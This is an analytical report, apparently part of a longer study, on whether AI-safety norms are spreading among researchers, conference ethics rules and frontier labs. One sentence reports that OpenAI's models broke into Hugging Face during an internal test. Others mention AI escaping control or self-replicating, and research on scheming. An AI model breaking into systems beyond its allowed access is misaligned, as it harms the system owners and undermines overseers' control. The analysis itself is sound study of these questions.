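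Ordinary turnover is high too. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. Most of the third who left OpenAI gave no public warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. That partly reflects how fast the company has grown, since most of its staff would be newer than Robinson even if nobody had left.

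To find out whether a norm of leaving is spreading, an investigator would need to compare turnover among safety researchers with turnover among similar engineers, before and after a resignation like Coxon's. The investigator would also need to ask those who left whether their colleagues' choices had influenced them, and to count arrivals as well as departures. Korbak, Wang and Balesni all knew the arguments about the danger well when they decided to join OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, where he studied AI misalignment.

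## What conference rules changed

Nearly all machine learning researchers submit papers to conferences, and conferences can tell them what to address in those papers. Since 2020, the largest conferences have asked authors to consider the harm their work might do. These rules may have created a norm, or authors may comply only as long as the rules require it.

### What people learn from an official decision

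An official decision can change people's sense of what others think without changing their own opinions. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the June 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, and published the results in 2017 as *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*. Just after the ruling, people became more likely to think that other Americans supported same-sex marriage, and according to Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), the increase was still there weeks later. Their own opinions did not reliably change. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard attributes this to other views, such as religious ones, that keep people's opinions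 stable.

Opinions did change in an experiment that Tankard and Paluck ran with another 1,673 people before the ruling. Presenting a favourable decision as likely increased both participants' own support and the support they perceived in others. The evidence is stronger for the effect on perceived norms, which appeared in both studies. That effect also matters more here, because a conference might get authors to report harms just by convincing them that the field expects it.

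This doesn't always work. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs* (2022), Clark et al. found that people perceived more public support for abortion, the opposite of what the ruling might have suggested. They attributed this to extensive news coverage of people who opposed the decision. Who makes the decision may also matter. Anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, although opinion in those states may have been changing faster anyway.

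In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt rules because outsiders regard them as proper, while daily work goes on as before. Such organisations avoid inspecting the work too closely, to keep it separate from the rules. A conference would fit this description if it required a paragraph about harms, barely checked what the paragraph said, and received the same research as before.

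### One paper in a hundred

Before 2020, influential papers almost never mentioned possible harms. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read over 3,500 sentences in 100 of the most highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, recording the values each paper promoted and whether it discussed negative impacts. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, the published version of the study, reports that 15% of the papers connected their work to a need in society and 1% discussed its negative potential. The study also forms part of Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

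Highly cited papers are not typical, but they are the ones students learn to imitate. Although these papers did not discuss harms, most respondents to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues wanted institutions to review work for potential harms before publication.

### The 2020 statement

NeurIPS required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a statement of its "broader impact", both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Researchers with very theoretical work could write that it did not apply to them, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on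 condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so very few were penalised.

Most authors complied. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and classed 10% as opting out, for example by writing "Not applicable". Its test was generous, since it counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt. Still, 75% of papers in the "theory" category attempted a statement even though the organisers had told such authors that they didn't need to, which is the best sign that the rule produced more than the minimum.

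The statements were short, with a mean of 169 words and a median of 138. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative terms per statement. They call this a crude proxy, but the result agrees with what people who read the statements more closely found.

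For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements. Some were specific, such as one that worked through the consequences for parole decisions. Others named a field the work might affect without explaining how. One team described the benefits of its work, then added that its method, like any other reinforcement learning method, "runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Some authors mentioned no harms.

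Efficiency was the most common subject, appearing in 30% of the statements, and authors usually presented it as a merit. The harms they described were mostly familiar ones. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted the impacts into eleven types, and none of them was catastrophe or loss of control. Some people worried about catastrophe had taken an interest in the exercise. Jan Leike, who later resigned from OpenAI over safety, helped write an unofficial guide for authors.

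### What authors thought of it

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey of 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those who had submitted spent under two hours on the broader impact statement. More than 75% believed the statement had no influence on the decision about their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it.

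One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another expected the statements to become "pro forma with time", because authors could copy from previous years. Others valued being made to think about consequences, and 44% agreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. The sample was small and anyone could take part, so the percentages are rough.

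These answers suggest that the rule did little to create normative expectations. Authors knew that the organisers wanted a statement, but most of those surveyed did not think that reviewers, who are their colleagues, cared what was in it. The rule also drew some backlash on social media. If the *Dobbs* result applies here, the loudest complaints may have led researchers to believe that their colleagues disliked the requirement, whatever most of them really thought.

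### A checklist instead

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the mandatory statement with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed negative societal impacts. They could do so anywhere in the paper or not at all. This was close to a test of whether discussing impacts had become a norm, because it showed how many authors would continue once they no longer had to.

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the accepted NeurIPS 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. The year before, 90% had attempted one. Researchers had a new reason to leave the discussion out, since it now counted towards the page limit (NeurIPS allowed one extra page, but they could fill it with anything). The search may have missed discussions that used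 other words, though Liu and colleagues found no missed discussions in a dozen papers they checked by hand.

A third is still far more than one in a hundred, but the checklist kept prompting authors, so we can't attribute the whole difference to a norm. Many of the discussions were also thin. In a random sample of 231, 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 2% the authors had put one into practice. Some authors argued that their paper posed no dangers beyond those of its whole subfield, and others left the problem to whoever used the method.

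*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined two music technology conferences. At ISMIR in 2024, 28% of papers used an optional extra page for ethics. At NIME, where a statement is compulsory, 49 of 50 AI papers included one, but many kept closely to the wording of the guidelines. Barnett and colleagues still want conferences to require a separate page and provide good examples. They also think the NeurIPS checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy.

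Conference rules sometimes work better when they ask for something specific. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that relied on crowdsourced workers. In 2020, 12% of these papers disclosed what the workers were paid. The conference's 2021 checklist asked about pay directly, and disclosure rose steeply. The checklist also asked whether an ethics board had reviewed the research, but disclosure of ethics review did not rise significantly. Getting a board's approval takes more work than reporting a wage, because it has to be planned before the study begins.

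### What the rules ask for now

The main conferences still ask about harm, in different ways.

| Conference | What it asks of authors | How harm comes up |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist with short justifications | A code of ethics covering eight areas of concern |
| ICML | A brief impact statement, outside the page limit | Societal consequences in general |
| ICLR | Adherence to a code of ethics, with an optional ethics statement | Reviewers can flag a paper under six categories |
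| ACL (language research) | A "Responsible NLP" checklist and a section on limitations | A question about potential risks |

None of these rules treats catastrophic risk as a separate subject. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers lists safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. Under safety, authors should consider whether people could use their technology "to harm, injure or kill people", or whether its side effects could do so. Authors could discuss extinction under that heading, but nothing prompts them to consider a system that escapes human control. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal and wants safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse.

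NeurIPS requires authors to complete the checklist but is lenient about their answers. Under the 2025 instructions, reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI fitness coaching, NeurIPS rejects any paper without the checklist before review. But the 2026 handbook tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" when the checklist asks whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts, explaining that it briefly mentions a benefit and does not address any negative impacts. ICML has gone further by including in its template a sentence authors can use to declare that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

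Ethics review has grown more than the statements have. About 265 NeurIPS papers went through it in 2021, up from the 13 that reached the advisers in 2020. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS recruited volunteers to review up to five papers each (NeurIPS, 2026). These reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

### After a reviewer objects

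*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ethics review changes research by following papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged. The team found 2,498 flagged submissions between 2022 and 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions of each paper to see what had happened to the part that worried the reviewer.

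| Change after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly a change in wording | 153 |
| A change to methods, procedures or both | 76 |

83% did not change the research itself. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper had been rejected and new reviewers would judge it. Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers".

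This looks a lot like Meyer and Rowan's separation of rules from practice, but some of it may have more innocent explanations. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer may have been wrong. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the largest change. On the other hand, some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

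Timing is probably a large part of the problem. By the time a reviewer objects, authors have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. The institute was responding to work by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. In 2021, the Partnership advised research leaders to review possible consequences earlier and to commend researchers who identify harms. It also wanted conferences to set up separate reviews for risky papers. Nishi and colleagues now recommend that conferences review the ethics of a project before authors submit the full paper, and that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

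### Counting safety papers

Researchers' choice of topics is a better measure of their conduct than what they write in a required paragraph. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the latest count, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, defined as work on frontier systems and misalignment; ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; and general capabilities.

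| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

The 2025 figure is close to Silva and Oduro's 6.4%, although both counts relied on language models and could share some errors. Using a much broader definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of AI research, across journals and conferences of all kinds.

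The conference rules probably did not cause this growth. The share barely changed in the two years after NeurIPS introduced its statement, then nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, as research on language models grew rapidly after the release of ChatGPT. Some of the increase may reflect that shift in subject, because language models give researchers more to interpret and attack. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) gives a similar warning about computer security, where papers may mention ethics more often only because the subfields that always did so have grown.

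The count also gives some idea of whether safety research still depends on its advocates, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect before a tipping point. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with a retrievable text (16%) had one. This is a lower bound, since the search covered a fixed list of organisations and missed some acknowledgments. Even if the true figure were twice as high, most safety papers would still come from people the advocates neither employed nor funded.

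That suggests that safety research can now spread without its original sponsors, though a norm may not be the reason. Papers on the topics most closely tied to catastrophe also remain rare. Scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk together account for 101 of the 2,328 safety papers, about 4%.

### How far the norm has come

The rules mainly advanced one of the four candidate norms, the reporting of possible harms. They give authors a place to discuss catastrophe but don't require it, and they don't address the pace of AI development. They may have helped a little with refusing unsafe work, since NeurIPS rejects some weapons research, but that is the conference's decision and doesn't apply to researchers who submit elsewhere.

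The norm of reporting harms has not reached internalisation, the stage at which people follow a norm without weighing whether to. Most authors stopped writing impact statements when they no longer had to, and most of those whose papers were flagged did not change their methods. A minority may well follow the norm, since some theorists wrote statements they could have skipped, and some authors continued in 2021 even though the statements took up space they could have used for results.

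Nobody seems to have measured how the rules affected expectations, where Tankard and Paluck's work suggests the effect would be largest. NeurIPS could do this fairly easily. Before the deadline, it could tell a random half of its authors what share of last year's papers named a specific harm and what share of reviewers thought papers should, then compare what the two halves wrote. The conference already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, including one in 2026 on how reviewers use language models.

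## Rival norms, opposition and reversal

Researchers who left impact statements out of their papers to save room for results may have been following an older professional norm, that a paper should teach its readers as much as possible, and were not necessarily indifferent to harm. Researchers had norms about sharing results, protecting people and doing useful work long before anyone asked them to talk about extinction, and someone who resists a safety norm may be following one of these instead.

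### Open publication and open weights

Scientists expect one another to publish their findings so that others can check and build on them. Many machine learning researchers extend this expectation to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because of possible misuse, many researchers objected. The company released it that November.

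In July 2026 a large group of companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces their campaign to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The companies conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers use advanced AI too, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argued that outsiders can inspect open models for flaws, while closed models may fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if society relies on a few closed models, one breach could do enormous damage.

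Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei three days later. Amodei agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he said, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The right answer on openness may differ from one danger to another. The case for openness is much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can release a fix overnight.

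The letter had 25 corporate signatories at launch, according to Fortune (2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). Amodei then stated that he had never advocated a ban. If a company has to explain why it hasn't signed, there is probably some social pressure to sign. But many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services built on open models, so their support is weak evidence of what their researchers believe.

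OpenAI endorsed both this letter and "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared four days later. The two are compatible, since the first is about releasing models and the second is about the speed of automated AI research. They would conflict if the weights of a model that could automate such research became public, because slowing down would then require the cooperation of everyone who had downloaded them.

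### Zuckerberg's objection to central control

On the day "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Mark Zuckerberg published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026) in The Wall Street Journal. He rejected the idea that AI systems or a small group of experts should decide what is best for society (Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He developed the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August, writing that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He thinks the same is true of cybersecurity and business. On this view, safety comes from a balance of power, and the most dangerous thing a lab can do is keep its strongest models to itself.

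The lawyer example depends on a court, where two sides meet under a judge. A pandemic has no such arrangement, and one attacker could do terrible harm no matter how many peaceful people had the same model. Zuckerberg himself acknowledges a harder case, in which a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's computing power might come to command more intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposes that several labs reach this point together, that most computing power serve people's own goals, and that labs "coordinate and adjust" if a system behaves harmfully. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that would make such coordination possible.

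His worry about who would control those tools is still a good one. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, ends with the question of who would control the brake, which the signatories had not answered.

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the letter and commented that AI was advancing at a pace society might not be ready for. Talk of risk had evidently reached Meta's senior researchers, even though Zuckerberg, their chief executive, disliked how rival labs talked about it. In the August essay, Zuckerberg also accepted a limit on his own authority by announcing that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models. He encouraged other labs to do something similar.

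### Present harms first

Many AI ethics researchers think that existing harms, such as those from biased or intrusive systems, should come first. Roytburg and Miller call one version of this the distraction argument. Its proponents argue that money, talent and attention are limited, so devoting them to speculative disasters leaves less for people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. Justice for these people keeps being postponed until future risks have been dealt with. This rival norm has identifiable victims and a short chain of cause and effect, features that Finnemore and Sikkink expected to help a norm succeed.

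Safety advocates reply that people can worry about both catastrophe and immediate harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with 10,800 participants in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. However, the participants were members of the public, and the distraction argument is also about researchers' budgets. A grant for studying deceptive models can't also pay for an audit of hiring software, unless the same methods serve both purposes. Roytburg and Miller think one method can sometimes serve both, because tools for seeing inside a model could help auditors look for bias.

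Engineers also argue that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. This difficulty may explain why engineers find safety problems easier to work on, but it is not a reason to think that catastrophe is more urgent.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps, and each can only happen so fast. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American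 adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so institutions should have time to adapt. If they are right, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse, for example by increasing inequality. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

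Slow adoption gives little protection against a system that does damage before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A lab can also use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for customers to change their habits. And the 2024 usage figures are old for a fast-moving field. But new technologies often cause accidents that lead to better precautions, so one break-in isn't enough to determine whether AI is a normal technology.

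### The cost of delay

If AI can help cure diseases, slowing the industry will delay cures, and people will die waiting for them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Zuckerberg says that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign labs take the lead.

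Nick Bostrom gave the most sweeping reply in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, because a delay would lose only a small part of a very long future and extinction would lose all of it. The calculation gives full weight to people who don't yet exist, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today, including those who are now ill, can reasonably reject it. A more modest reply is that limits on training new models would leave existing ones in use.

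Suppose a restriction does 1 unit of harm if AI would have been controllable anyway, and prevents 50 units of harm if AI would otherwise be uncontrollable (the numbers are invented). The restriction is worth having if the chance of losing control is above about 2%. If it does 10 units of harm instead of 1, the chance must be above about 17%. Two researchers who both put the danger at 5%, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, could therefore disagree about the restriction because they disagree about how much harm it would do, or whether it would work.

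### Two communities that seldom write together

People are less likely to pick up one another's norms if they rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords in the papers to classify researchers as safety or ethics. Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group. A randomly chosen safety researcher and ethics researcher had a 16.9% chance of being connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels.

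This separation matters more if speaking about catastrophe is a complex contagion, meaning that people start doing it only after several of their contacts have. A fairness researcher with one co-author at a safety lab may hear the argument about extinction and still keep quiet, because everyone else she works with thinks it is a distraction.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few brokers, because the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% when the camp labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors having many collaborators and would exist without any split. The camps also overlap, with just over half of the 4,564 authors having used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship data also don't show who reads whose papers or who argues with whom at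 conferences.

### When an opinion becomes a badge

A norm can also stall among people who meet every day if adopting it seems to mean joining the other side. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues tested this around the 2020 US elections in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022). Participants had an incentive to make the same choice. Once they had settled on a norm, the investigators changed the incentives to favour a different one. Some groups chose between neutrally labelled options, and others chose between options marked with partisan images, which did not affect the payments.

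The groups with neutral labels formed a norm slowly but switched quickly, while those with partisan labels formed one quickly and then got stuck in disagreement that cost them money. Ehret and colleagues conclude that even a trivial link between a choice and an identity "destroyed tipping entirely".

Something similar could happen in the invented lab of 1,000 researchers, where all 600 worried people end up speaking once the penalty for speaking alone falls to 38 points. Suppose half of those 600 would lose another 5 points by speaking, because colleagues would see them as "doomers", a mocking term for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Only about 23 people would then speak. The other 300 would face no extra penalty, but most of them would stay quiet too, because they were waiting for the first 300 to speak.

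Party loyalty during a presidential election is probably much stronger than any division among machine learning researchers, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect. But the researcher who recalled in 2022 that mentioning AGI safety marked people as members of an online subculture was describing this kind of link between a choice and a group identity. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, a plain-language account of the experiment, suggests trying to separate a choice from its identity markers before encouraging people to change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did roughly that in 2016 by using a cleaning robot to discuss dangers that many people associated with Bostrom.

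### Where the norms have not travelled

Researchers who work far from language models may have little reason to discuss an AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more typical danger in such work is a tool like the sepsis predictor built by the medical software company Epic, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The norm of reporting possible harms still suits this work well.

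Elon Musk's concern about AI safety has not guaranteed that xAI follows other labs' practices. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and founded xAI that year. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised it in public. Their criticism is good evidence of a norm, because they treated safety reports as something every lab owed its peers. A year later, fewer than 20 of the launch-day signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" came from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so xAI supplied very few, if any. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the open-weights letter.

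Some prominent scientists in China discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe openly. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Hinton and Bengio in a statement from Beijing that called for red lines, including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, though he was talking mainly about jobs, not loss of control.

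The norm of openness seems better established in Chinese labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that contributing to it earned respect. In Sunstein's terms, esteem acts as a subsidy for releasing a model's weights. Statements by a few well-known people don't show what ordinary staff think, and neither does the absence of Chinese labs from "Pacing the Frontier", since their employees had little reason to petition the US government.

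The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down (The Next Web). Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China may be possible, at least on preventing biological weapons, because that is in China's interest too.

### How norms weaken

Norms can also weaken after they have been accepted. In *Norm Regress* (2009), Ryder McKeown used the US government's challenge to the ban on torture after 2001 to describe how Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle can run backwards. A powerful actor challenges an accepted norm, others stop defending it, and it may eventually disappear. In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn emphasized punishment more. If nobody punishes the first violators, others learn that they can break the norm too.

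AI companies' safety policies create expectations about what a responsible lab does, though they are not social norms in Bicchieri's sense. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened theirs.

| Date | Company | What it loosened | What it kept or added |
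|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | A duty to halt development of the most dangerous models until it has specified safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Put that standard into effect for some models the same month |
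| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gave up its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever rivals did | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |

Under its April 2025 clause, OpenAI would relax requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment, and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not list persuasion among the three kinds of risk the company tracks most closely.

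Anthropic's change in 2026 went further. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its announcement, *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, gives three more reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

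Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show they have contained catastrophic risk, but Anthropic can't yet match them. In effect, it has gone from promising to act alone to being a conditional follower with a threshold of 100%. If it had five such competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%. Anthropic has not promised to delay if even one close rival is careless, although it later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

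This fits the first step of McKeown's account, since Anthropic openly argued that the old commitment could do harm. The company was punished mostly through criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought it had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. The evidence for a reverse cascade is weaker. OpenAI had written its own escape clause ten months earlier, so it was not copying Anthropic, and both companies may have been responding to the same competition.

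OpenAI also became stricter in some respects later in 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it proposed making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November it described how it contains and monitors models during research as well as after release (*Managing frontier AI risk*). As Anthropic points out, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks. Companies may therefore keep publishing them even if they lose enthusiasm for the practice, though as a legal duty rather than a norm.

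OpenAI's duty to halt development became relevant on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached its "Critical" threshold for the first time. The model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt only until it has specified safeguards that would meet its standard for such models, so it may never have to stop if it specifies them early enough.

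## Telling a cascade from a shared reaction to events

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of its own. These pauses came during and after a summer in which more than a thousand lab employees asked for ways to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said the momentum had reached "a historic tipping point". Strictly speaking, a tipping point requires people to influence one another. But the employees had also all just read the same alarming news and may have responded to it separately, like Weber's pedestrians opening their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

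### The reflection problem

Suppose that after an accident at one lab, the share of staff who talk publicly about catastrophe rises by 30 percentage points there and by 10 at a second lab. (These numbers are invented.) People may have reacted only to the news and not to their colleagues. Or the news may have directly caused a rise of only 15 points at the first lab and 5 at the second, with people then adding half of whatever rise they saw around them. Both explanations fit the figures, since 15 plus half of 30 is 30, and 5 plus half of 10 is 10.

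Let *r* be the rise in the share of researchers who speak up, *d* the direct effect of the news, and *β* the strength of colleagues' influence. Then *r* = *d* + *βr*, so *r* = *d*/(1 − *β*). An outsider sees only *r*, and any *β* from zero up to but not including one can produce it with a suitable *d*. The outsider therefore can't tell a shared reaction (*β* = 0) from a cascade (*β* > 0) by the rise alone. The difference matters for a lab planning a staff briefing, because a briefing that directly gets 10% of the lab to speak up will end with 20% speaking up if *β* is one half, but only 10% if *β* is zero.

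In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Charles Manski (1991) called this the reflection problem, because a group's average behaviour reflects the behaviour of the people it is supposed to explain. He showed that we can't use data on behaviour to measure how strongly a group influences its members when they all share the direct cause, as the staff of one lab share news about their employer. An analyst may even find strong influence where there is none. If she uses each lab's average to predict what its employees do, she will get a nearly one-for-one relationship because she computed the average from those employees.

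Knowing who acted first may not show whether researchers influenced each other or reacted to the same event. A researcher who signs a letter on Thursday may be following a colleague who signed on Tuesday, or may have read the same article two days later. Manski noted that some studies assume people copy others immediately, while other studies assume a lag of a few years or a generation, usually without evidence for the assumed timing.

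### Friends who jump off the same bridge

Close colleagues also tend to be alike to begin with, which is called homophily. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) use the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because they share the love of thrills that made them friends, or because the bridge is collapsing under them both. Holding Joey back would help to stop Ian only if Joey's jump affects Ian's.

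Homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate, can look very much like influence. Suppose half of a lab's researchers are worried about catastrophe. In any week, a worried researcher posts about it with probability 40% and an unworried one with probability 5%, and nobody reads anyone else's posts. Each researcher has one close colleague, who shares her attitude in 80% of cases. The chance that she posts this week is 31% if her colleague posted last week and 20% if her colleague didn't. The chances differ only because her colleague's post is evidence of her own attitude.

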